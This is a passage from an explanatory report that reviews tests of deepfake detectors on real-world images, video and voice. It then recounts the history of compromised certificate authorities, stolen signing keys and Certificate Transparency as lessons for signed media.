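Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that had circulated publicly. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media or by submitting them to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The fakes came from whatever tools people were using that year, so the test can't separate familiar generators from unfamiliar ones. For each medium, Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source detectors, first as published and then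 after retraining on 60 percent of the material. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024.

| Medium | Open-source AUROC on earlier test sets | Open-source AUROC on the 2024 material | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 86% | 89% |
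| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 69% | 82% |

Detectors that had been nearly perfect in laboratory tests did little better than guessing on this material. Retraining helped a great deal with video and audio. The retrained detectors came close to the best commercial ones, so Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage lies mainly in their training data. But the retrained detectors were trained and tested on different parts of the same collection, so their training data included fakes from the same year as the test, and the best video detector still got a quarter of the items wrong. On real-world material, accuracy may stay well below 95 percent even for known generators.

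The test had few easy cases because people mostly submit clips they can't judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues also compare the detectors with human analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90 percent or more because the analysts rarely disagreed. But the analysts could search for the original footage and read fact-checks, while the detectors had only the file. Much of the analysts' advantage may come from checking provenance by hand, as K did with the clip of the Indian minister.

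The best commercial image detector was right 99 percent of the time when it flagged an image as fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. On this material, a flag was therefore strong evidence that an image was fake, while a clean result was fairly weak evidence that it was genuine.

### Genuine photographs and AI edits

How often a detector wrongly flags genuine images can vary widely between tests. In April and May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, ran 15 authentic news photographs and satellite images of the US–Iran war through five detectors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that 13 percent of the verdicts were false alarms. NewsGuard also had chatbots make two edited versions of each image, one with better lighting and a blurred background and one with a changed meaning, such as a ship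 that now appeared to be sinking.

| Detector | Authentic images flagged as AI | Light edits flagged as AI | Heavy edits flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

(Blachez and colleagues give Hive's last result both as nine images and as 73 percent, which would be eleven.)

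Hive and Sightengine made no false alarms but missed more heavy edits than the other detectors, which looks like the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses. Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools, and NewsGuard used the cheapest version of each. The right answer for the light edits isn't obvious. AI did alter those pictures, so the label "AI" is accurate, but it may well lead readers to conclude that the event never happened. At least one detector disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

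Other tests also found that detectors do poorly on edited photographs. The New York Times ran over 1,000 scans with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many caught a simple AI portrait and most recognised genuine pictures, but they did worse on an invented harbour scene, and most missed AI edits to real photographs. Most also labelled the doctored picture from the White House as real. Young and colleagues say that pictures with an AI-made part are harder to detect than wholly synthetic ones. Most of an edited photograph is a genuine recording, so a detector that averages over the whole picture finds few signs of AI.

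*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 100 images, chosen to be difficult. Five of the detectors were commercial services, seven were general chatbots and 24 were open-source programs. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that always answered "fake" would be 79 percent accurate. The study therefore ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a program and 1 for a perfect one. By that measure the typical commercial service did best, followed by the typical chatbot and then the typical open-source detector, although the best open-source detectors did about as well as the best chatbots. Some detectors generally gave fake images higher scores than genuine ones, but their default threshold for calling an image fake was badly placed, as Originality.ai's was for text. Only 21 of the images were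 genuine, so one false alarm changes a detector's false positive rate by almost 5 percentage points, and small differences in the ranking mean little.

### Video from current generators

The largest of the 2026 video tests simulates a likely form of misinformation, in which somebody takes a still from a real crisis and has an AI model invent what happened next. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame and a description of each clip to nine video generators, including Kling, Runway, Hailuo and Seedance 2.0, which produced 16,056 synthetic clips. They removed the sound and saved real and synthetic clips in the same format, so that detectors couldn't tell them apart by their encoding.

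Seven research detectors designed between 2020 and 2025 had reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public test sets. On the new clips, their average AUROC was 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real clips, they caught 3 to 8 percent of the synthetic ones on average, about what random flagging would catch. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairings, the detector tended to give real clips higher "fake" scores than the synthetic ones.

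Liang and colleagues also tested AI models that can analyze video and explain their verdicts. For these models, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real clips passed and the share of fakes caught. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63 percent, ranging from 54 percent on clips from Seedance 2.0 to about 75 percent on clips from LTX, an open-source generator. BusterX++, a model trained specifically to detect AI video, labeled nearly every clip real and caught fewer than one fake in ten.

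Smaller studies also found that detectors do poorly on the newest generators. *WeVisForensics* (2026), a November paper that introduces a new detector, gives results for two others published in 2025. These averaged 49 and 57 percent accuracy on a collection that included Sora 2, Kling and Seedance videos. The better one, ReStraV, caught only one in eight of the Sora 2 videos. Its AUROC also fell from 0.99 to about 0.56 in the test by Liang and colleagues.

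These are free research programs, and none of the tests ran a commercial video detector on the same clips. Microsoft's 95 percent could still be right for a private detector whose developers retrain it whenever a new generator appears. There is much less public evidence on commercial video detectors, mainly the 78 percent that Chandra and colleagues measured on fakes from 2024.

### Chatbots as detectors

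Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a dedicated detector. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested three chatbots on 20 false news videos that it had made with OpenAI's Sora, asking two questions about each, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). When the videos lacked Sora's visible logo, Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated in 95 percent of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 92.5 percent and Gemini in 78 percent. With the logo, the failure rates were 30 percent, 7.5 percent and zero, so the chatbots had relied mostly on the logo.

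Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a failure. That is reasonable, since a refusal doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a video is real, but it means the failure rates overstate how often the chatbots mistook AI-generated videos for real ones. The test included no genuine videos, so it couldn't measure a false positive rate. More worryingly, the chatbots seldom warned users of their limits. Only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers said that it couldn't detect AI content, although an OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that it has no such ability. In some cases the chatbots also said that news reports supported the invented event.

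Chatbots placed in the middle of the ranking by Deshmukh and colleagues, which suggests that they do better on still images and with more careful instructions. But in the test by The New York Times, ChatGPT failed to recognise a picture it had made moments earlier. The watermark checkers that some AI companies offer for their own output are a different kind of tool.

### Voice

Detectors seem to work better on cloned speech than on video, but the evidence has large gaps. Seven of the tools The New York Times tested could check audio. The two best, from Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised AI voices with high confidence, even in heavily altered recordings, and also correctly identified the genuine voices. The newspaper published no error rates.

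Chandra and colleagues measured 89 percent accuracy for the best commercial audio detector, which missed 16 percent of the fakes. Their labelling method probably inflated its score. When they couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it contained audible oddities and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Commercial detectors therefore helped determine the labels used to test commercial detectors, and fakes that sounded flawless and had no traceable source were likely left out of the test.

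The retrained open-source detectors reached 82 to 86 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 18 percentage points lower when music was playing, mainly because the detectors missed more fakes. It was about 8 points lower with background noise and 7 points lower for languages other than English. According to Young and colleagues, detectors generally have such problems because genuine speech varies so much. Voices differ in language, accent, age and sex, and recordings differ in quality and compression.

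The second gap is that neither test reports results for speech sent over a phone line, which is how many cloned voices reach their targets. Chandra and colleagues used recordings with an average sampling rate of about 45 kHz, whereas a traditional phone line carries speech sampled at 8 kHz and discards the higher frequencies. Any traces of cloning in those frequencies would not reach the listener. A bank would be unwise to assume that 89 percent accuracy on social media clips carries over to its call centre. Young and colleagues advise combining voice checks with strong authentication, such as a second factor.

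### Why accuracy falls

A detector's accuracy can vary widely on new generators, which may leave traces that are fainter than those in its training data or different from them. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that was 86 percent accurate on one generator absent from its training data, and 97 and 91 percent accurate on two kinds of video in an outside collection. It was only 37 percent accurate on a third kind, in which the generator animates a still picture, because the training set contained nothing similar. The detector also did poorly on videos from Sora and Veo.

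Detection accuracy depends on more than whether a detector was trained on a generator's images. *REALIS* (2026) found that detectors did about equally well on image generators that had contributed to the detectors' training and on those that had not, with AUROCs of around 0.86. On a separate set of "Expert" generators, the AUROC was about 0.75. Some generators seem to leave less for a detector to find, as Sadasivan and colleagues predicted would happen as models improve.

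Detectors sometimes learn differences that have nothing to do with AI. Liang and colleagues found that Skyra, a specially trained video detector, flagged clips far more often if they ended at exactly five seconds. In its training data, that length correlated with one of the two labels. When they replaced the time stamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy fell from about 69 percent to 55 percent. A test set with the same correlation would have made Skyra look like a good detector.

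Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS have built a shared test set to expose such failures. *MNW benchmark* (2025) describes over 50,000 images, videos and audio clips from as many generators as possible, with relatively few from each. It concludes that most detectors still have significant difficulty recognising the output of many different generators. Microsoft allows the set, last updated in spring 2026, to be used only for evaluation, because a detector trained on it would pass without having learned anything general.

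Compression also makes fakes harder to detect. Many traces of a generator are faint, fine-grained patterns, and software that shrinks files for the web discards detail that people won't miss. Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing a video by compressing it again, reducing its size and frame rate, and adding a news logo. Five versions of the specially trained detectors caught 46 percent of the fakes on average before this treatment and 1.4 percent afterwards, because they now classified almost everything as real.

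Poor image quality can also make detectors flag genuine photographs, the heads of ZeroGPT and AI or Not both told NewsGuard. ZeroGPT's head added that news images from conflict zones often have the blur and high contrast that can cause these errors. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that analysis gave no reliable result for 36 percent of the suspected deepfakes the organization's rapid response team examined, for reasons such as poor media quality or training data that didn't resemble the case.

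### Deliberate evasion and misplaced trust

In most of these tests, nobody tries to defeat the detector. A determined opponent can look for small edits to a file that change the detector's result without changing what people see. Young and colleagues cite research in which such attacks cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 70 percent, and in some cases below 30 percent.

Defenders can respond by attacking their own detector and retraining it on the results. In Microsoft's experiments, this lowered the success rate of one "black-box" attack from 41 percent to 2 percent. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees the detector's answers but not its inner workings. Young and colleagues expect the method to stop less sophisticated attackers. It is unlikely to work as well against attacks the defenders haven't thought of, for much the same reason that training on old generators gives limited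 protection against new ones. Young and colleagues also recommend offering detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and withholding confidence scores, because attackers can learn from each answer. These restrictions would make detectors safer but less useful to the public, who would lose access to both the tools and their confidence scores.

People are also more likely to believe the remaining mistakes of a better detector, and Young and colleagues expect the most damaging mistakes to be fakes that a trusted detector labels genuine. They think detectors are useful mainly to forensic experts who know how the tools fail. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) similarly distinguishes such experts from ordinary users of political deepfake detectors, who are more likely to accept a result without questioning it.

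A trusted detector can also mislead people by flagging something genuine. Hive flagged none of NewsGuard's 15 authentic images as AI-generated. During the Iran war, however, it rated a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinking coffee as 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Netanyahu had posted the video to show that he was alive, but social media users circulated Hive's score as proof that he was dead. A comparison with other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was real.

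## The record of compromised certificate authorities and stolen signing keys

Signed media are too new to show how signing holds up over decades of attacks, so the best substitute is the record of website certificates, which have been in use since 1995. The web's public key infrastructure (PKI) has the same main parts as C2PA: certificate chains, trust lists and revocation. Criminals and governments have had strong reasons to abuse it, and browser makers have published much of what went wrong.

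Recovering from a failed certificate authority is easier on the web than in signed media because a browser checks a website's certificate on every visit. The browser's maker can change the trust list and the site can install a certificate from another authority, after which the old certificate hardly matters. A signed photograph, however, circulates for years in copies that its maker can't recall or sign again. Fakes signed before anyone noticed the failure stay in circulation, and so do genuine pictures whose signatures depend on an authority that nobody trusts any more.

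### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, an intruder first broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. By 1 July the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the eight certificate-issuing servers, and on 10 July produced the first false certificate.

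DigiNotar's defences were poor. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), a single user name and weak password gave access to all the issuing servers. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection.

DigiNotar kept its secret keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to use keys without releasing them. This didn't help, because the intruder controlled the servers that sent requests to the device and could get certificates signed whenever a key was active. A camera's secure enclave has the same limitation, since it signs whatever reaches it.

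Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The certificates covered sites belonging to Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad, among others. All of them carried DigiNotar's genuine signature, so they always passed the mathematical checks.

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's records started working again. It revoked 332 certificates over the next eight days, but missed one that covered google.com's subdomains, including Gmail. In a later statement quoted by Softpedia (2011), the company said an outside audit at the time had found that all the false certificates were revoked. DigiNotar did not tell the browser makers or the public.

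From 4 August, somebody used the missed certificate on a large scale against people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely corrupted the records that tell browsers where to find a website, sending people who asked for Google to a different server. Browsers normally warn users when a server has no valid certificate for the website's name. Because the attacker's server had one for Google, most browsers showed nothing unusual while the attacker could read emails and collect passwords.

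Google's Chrome was an exception because it had an extra check on the certificates of Google's own sites. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

By then, DigiNotar's server had received queries from 298,140 internet addresses checking whether the false certificate was still valid. Hoogstraaten and colleagues traced 95 percent of these addresses to Iran, and a sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays that people use to hide their location. The count only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent the query.

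Revoking the known certificates was not enough, because there could be others that nobody had found. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same servers, and the google.com certificate didn't appear in the issuing system's records. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives this uncertainty as one of three reasons for removing the company from Firefox permanently. The others were that attackers were already using the certificates, and that DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, even though some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site.

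On 30 August, DigiNotar's parent company still expected minimal effect on the business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Four days later, the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took control of its operations, and officials soon advised citizens to go back to pen and paper. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

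An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year against the European standard for certificate authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The audits evidently did not ensure that DigiNotar had a strong administrator password, so a passed audit is fairly weak evidence that an authority is secure.

### A weak partner, poor controls and repeated violations

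Comodo, a much larger certificate authority than DigiNotar, let partner companies check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. On 15 March 2011, four months before the first false DigiNotar certificate, an attacker got into one partner's account and ordered nine certificates for sites that included Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) correctly emphasises that nobody had compromised its own keys or infrastructure. The attacker did not need to, because Comodo's systems signed whatever the partner requested.

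Comodo noticed almost immediately, revoked the certificates and alerted the browser makers. It saw only one of the nine certificates in use, on a site in Iran, and had already revoked it. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticises the company for relying on partners whose network security it did not oversee. But Mozilla kept Comodo on its trust list, and later explained that Comodo, unlike DigiNotar, had contained the problem and reported it at once. Comodo's size may also have protected it. ENISA estimated that Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and noted that an authority that large could be considered too large to fail.

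Symantec was larger still, and its problems lasted for years. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum questioned some Symantec certificates. Symantec first reported 127, but the number grew to at least 30,000 as Google asked more questions. At least four outside organisations had been able to issue certificates through Symantec's systems without proper supervision, and Symantec had known of some of the deficiencies without disclosing them. Google complained that the checks behind these certificates were inadequate, but did not describe any attack that used them.

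Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of valid website certificates in early 2015, so a large part of the web would have shown errors if browsers had stopped trusting Symantec at once. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal that ended in October 2018, 21 months after the forum post. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

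Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. There was no break-in and no known false certificate for a famous site. Chrome continued to accept older Entrust certificates until they expired, so websites had time to switch. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, the new name for Comodo's former certificate business (Entrust, 2025).

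Google did much the same to two smaller authorities the following year, when its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would no longer trust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock by default. Google requires an authority to provide enough value to users to justify the risk of trusting it. This is much stricter than waiting for proof of an attack, and it is easier to apply to an authority whose customers can easily switch to another.

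### The weakest link

Google was not a DigiNotar customer and could not have prevented the false certificate by protecting its own keys. A browser normally accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on its list. ENISA counted about 600 authorities that browsers trusted in this way, and noted that larger ones also worked with hundreds of resellers.

If each of *n* authorities has a probability *p* of letting an impostor through in a given year, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does so is

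1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that *p* is 0.1 percent, so that each authority fails on average once in a thousand years. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 percent with 10 authorities and 45 percent with 600. ENISA's count may overstate the number of independent organisations, since after the DigiNotar attack Mozilla contacted only 54 authorities with root certificates in its software. Even with 54, the chance is about 5 percent, and one failure can put every website at risk.

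ENISA points out that the arrangement also gives websites little reason to pay for a careful authority, because a careless one can still issue certificates for their domain names. News agencies that sign their footage have the same problem.

One remedy is pinning, which means telling the checking software which authorities a particular name uses. Chrome's built-in check of Google's own sites was an early version of this, and it exposed the DigiNotar attack. Mozilla considered doing the same, but Daniel Veditz, who answered readers' questions about DigiNotar for Mozilla, objected that writing such rules into the browser would not scale to the whole web. Pinning may be more practical for a newsroom that regularly checks footage from a few dozen ministries and agencies. A shorter trust list would also reduce the risk, but it would leave more honest signers without a trusted signature.

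### Why revocation worked badly

Revocation was supposed to limit the damage from such failures. An authority could publish a list of revoked certificates for browsers to download, or run a server that browsers could query about a single certificate. The second method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), had three serious weaknesses in 2011.

The first problem was that browsers generally connected to a site anyway when the certificate status server did not answer. Status servers sometimes fail, and Mozilla feared that refusing every site without a valid answer would break a significant portion of the legitimate web. But an attacker who can redirect a connection to a false website can often block the status query too, so the check could fail just when people needed it. ENISA wanted browsers to show a clear warning when no answer arrived.

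Browsers could also get a wrong answer from DigiNotar's server, which returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of, as the protocol then allowed. False certificates that had left no trace in the company's records therefore passed the check. On 1 September, Fox-IT had the server changed to return "revoked" for unknown certificates.

The third weakness was poor privacy, because each query revealed to the authority which site someone at a given IP address was visiting. Fox-IT could estimate the number of Iranian victims only because their browsers had sent this information to DigiNotar. The non-profit authority Let's Encrypt, which issues more website certificates than any other, gave privacy as its main reason for shutting down its OCSP service in 2025.

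Browser makers responded by distributing revocation information themselves. During the Comodo incident, Mozilla wrote the serial numbers of the false certificates into a Firefox update, which took a week to reach users. Firefox and Chrome now regularly download compact revocation lists, so they don't have to query a certificate authority about each site, and an attacker can't defeat the check just by blocking one request.

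The industry also shortened the life of certificates, so that a false one stops working fairly soon even if nobody revokes it. Google proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec's certificates in 2017 for this reason, when website certificates could last more than three years. The general limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days in 2029.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice, explains that the Indian authority eMudhra had generated the keys for eight of its intermediate certificates incorrectly, so anyone could work out the secret keys from the certificates. A researcher called Wayne proved this by using each key to sign the message "We have a problem here". Wayne reported the certificates to the browser makers on 17 October 2026. Firefox and Chrome blocked them that day, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Arghire (2026)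 also reported the blocking in *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys*.

This was much faster than in 2011, but the keys had been recoverable for 18 months. The main browsers were probably safe in that period, because they also require certificates to appear in public logs, and nobody has found suspicious entries there. Many other programs check neither the logs nor revocation lists, so they remained exposed until their makers issued updates. The notice lists more than a dozen software packages that needed updating, including Ubuntu, Python and Node.js.

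Tools that check signed media could easily end up in the same position as those programs. A photo app or a newsroom's archive software won't receive a revocation list within hours, as a browser can from its maker, unless its developer arranges for one. Short-lived certificates would also help less with media than with websites, because a false website stops working when its certificate expires, while a fake photograph time-stamped before the expiry date stays valid.

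### Stolen keys for signing software

Software companies sign their programs so that an operating system can check who made them. Signed software is a closer parallel to signed media than website certificates are, because a program is also a file that people copy and keep, and a time-stamp lets its signature remain valid after the certificate expires.

The most famous theft involved Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Stuxnet installed drivers, programs with deep access to Windows, that carried a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. The first driver was signed in January 2010, so the signature had helped the worm for about six months before VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate in July. Researchers then found a related driver signed with a key belonging to JMicron, also a Taiwanese company. The two companies had offices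 in the same science park, which led to speculation about a physical break-in, but nobody has publicly established how the attackers obtained the keys.

Ordinary criminals also use valid signatures, not only governments with the resources to build something like Stuxnet. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) found 189 malicious programs with valid signatures, made under 111 different certificates. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of those certificates. Some of the signing keys were stolen, and other certificates had been issued to impostors using the names of real companies. The study searched for suspicious cases, so it can't show what share of all malware carries a valid signature.

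Revocation is harder for files than for websites because the authority revoking a software certificate has to choose the date it became untrustworthy. Programs time-stamped before that date continue to pass. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *The Broken Shield* that authorities sometimes set the date too late, so the signatures on malware signed before it remained valid after the revocation.

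Suppose a thief copies a news agency's signing key in March and the agency finds out in September. If the certificate authority revokes the certificate from September, six months of signed fakes remain valid. If it revokes from March, the fakes fail validation, but so do all the genuine pictures the agency signed with that key in those six months. The agency could publish a list of the genuine ones if it kept good records, but validators would need a way to check it. If nobody can establish when the theft took place, any revocation date is a guess. Nikon faced a decision of this kind in 2025, when it revoked the certificates it had issued for signed photographs.

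### Finding and removing the party at fault

Signing failures are easier to trace and contain than detection failures. The false google.com certificate listed DigiNotar as its issuer, so the Iranian user's forum post was enough to show which company had failed. Most browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within a week, which protected their users from all of its false certificates, including those nobody had found.

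A detector's mistake has no comparable remedy. The developer can add the missed fake to the training data, but this may not help with the next generator, and it does nothing for people who use a different detector. A miss also doesn't usually mean that somebody broke a rule, since even a well-made detector misses some fakes. An authority that issues a certificate for google.com to someone other than Google has clearly done something wrong, and other authorities can see what happens to it. Ryan Hurst, who has worked with certificate authorities for over two decades, estimates that browsers remove an authority about every 15 months.

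But a failure can be traced only after somebody notices it. The attack in Iran had been running on a large scale for more than three weeks when Chrome's warning exposed it, and a false certificate for a site without Chrome's special protection might have lasted longer. Public logs of issued certificates have since made detection easier, but false certificates from the Croatian authority Fina still went unnoticed for more than a year.

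The party named in a certificate may also be a victim. DigiNotar, Realtek and JMicron did not carry out the attacks that used their signatures. Fox-IT found several internet addresses in Iran and a script at DigiNotar containing the same boastful phrase that had appeared in the Comodo attack. Comodo concluded that a state was probably responsible, but a self-described 21-year-old hacker took credit for both break-ins. Similarly, a trusted signature on a fake video would lead investigators to the owner of a key or camera, but not necessarily to the person who made the fake.

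Removing a certificate authority also harms its honest customers. Mozilla at first exempted DigiNotar's certificates for the Dutch government, at the government's request, but dropped the exemption days later when the government withdrew its assurance that they were safe. Mozilla's public record of the eMudhra case, *eMudhra* (2026), links to reports that two Indian government sites would no longer load. Mozilla had by then removed one of eMudhra's root certificates, and Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) relays a report that the company was leaving the global market for website certificates.

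The affected sites could buy new certificates. Photographers whose authority was removed from a trust list could sign future pictures under another authority, but validators might no longer trust the pictures those photographers had already published. Browser makers could keep accepting older Entrust certificates because those would expire within about a year. A media trust list that made the same exception would have to accept old signatures indefinitely, and would need independent time-stamps to stop a dishonest authority from backdating new ones.

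## What public certificate logs caught and what they missed

A special check in Chrome for Google's own sites exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate. Other website owners had no practical way to learn which certificates the world's authorities had issued in their names. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the DigiNotar attack motivated Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs of website certificates. Google engineers published its standard in 2013.

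The logs expose a wrong certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing it, or a browser from accepting it if it meets the formal requirements. They protect users only if someone later reads the log, recognises the certificate as wrong and gets the authority or the browser makers to act.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Suppose a bank orders a certificate for its website.

1. The authority writes a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate but which browsers won't accept, and submits it to several logs.
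2. Each log answers with a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate and delivers it to the bank.
4. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps as well as the authority's signature, and refuses the certificate if it has too few.
5. Monitors, programs that download every new log entry, look for certificates that name the bank and alert it. The bank knows what it ordered, so it can recognise a certificate it didn't.

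Chrome, Firefox and Safari require timestamps from at least two different log operators, according to Treitz's formal analysis, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (September 2026). Certificate authorities that get this wrong find out quickly. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, a post on agwa.name, Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, counts 16 authorities that mishandled a routine change of logs within about a week and issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected.

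The rule applies to certificates, not directly to the authorities that issue them. In *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025), a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, Jeremy Rowley doubted that any browser maker requires authorities to log their certificates.

A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly remove an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, the operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, illustrate it with four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left (‖ means "followed by"):

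- *A* = H(0 ‖ *a*), and likewise *B*, *C* and *D*
- *AB* = H(1 ‖ *A* ‖ *B*) and *CD* = H(1 ‖ *C* ‖ *D*)
- root = H(1 ‖ *AB* ‖ *CD*)

The 0 and 1 keep anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator regularly signs the current root, which commits the operator to everything in the tree.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the tree. For *d*, the proof consists of two hashes, *C* and *AB*. Someone who has *d* computes *D* from it, combines *C* and *D* into *CD*, combines *AB* and *CD* into a root, and compares that root with the one the operator signed. If the two match, *d* is in the tree, because nobody knows a practical way to find different data that lead to the same root. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates has about 30 hashes.

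A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. If a log of four certificates grows by two, *e* and *f*, the new root is H(1 ‖ old root ‖ *EF*). Anyone who kept the old root needs only the hash *EF* to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

Browsers rely on a timestamp that the log's operator signs as a promise to add the certificate. They don't request inclusion proofs themselves, because doing so would take time and would tell the operator which sites a person visits. The same privacy problem helped to end online revocation checks. A dishonest operator could therefore sign a timestamp and never add the entry. An operator could also show one tree to the monitors and another to everybody else.

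### Misconduct that the logs exposed

Symantec was the first large authority to get into serious trouble because of the logs. At the time, Chrome required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, which are expensive and involve more checks on the applicant. In September 2015, SecurityWeek reports, Google learned from the logs that Symantec's subsidiary Thawte had issued an Extended Validation precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec said its staff had made it for internal testing, and an audit found 23 such test certificates, covering five organisations.

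Google then found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Such checks are the clearest advantage of a public log. When DigiNotar wrongly said in 2011 that it had revoked all the false certificates, no outsider could check. Symantec's account was also incomplete, but anyone could compare it with the logs.

The January 2017 forum post that eventually led to Symantec's removal also came from a search of the logs. TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs* quotes Ayer, who wrote the post after finding 108 improper certificates. Ayer worked for neither Symantec nor a browser maker.

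As far as anyone knows, these cases involved carelessness rather than an attack. The logs may also have deterred attackers, who would have to publish evidence against themselves before the main browsers accepted a false certificate. Ryan Hurst makes this point on the blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) but concedes that nobody knows how many attackers were deterred.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

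The Fina case shows how long a wrongly issued certificate can go unnoticed in public logs. Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services to many websites, also runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that tells devices where to find websites. A device making an encrypted connection to this service checks a certificate for the address itself. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

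The certificates looked odd. The one Cloudflare reproduces names a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the domain names listed with the address were unregistered. Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour, but the other seven lasted between nine days and more than three months. Someone at Fina had apparently noticed the certificates by 6 November 2024, when it revoked three within five minutes, but it issued six more in 2025.

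The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not react until September 2025. On 1 September somebody posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. On 3 September it responded to *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message on Mozilla's mailing list listing three still-valid certificates. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Other readers of the list soon found more faulty Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle.

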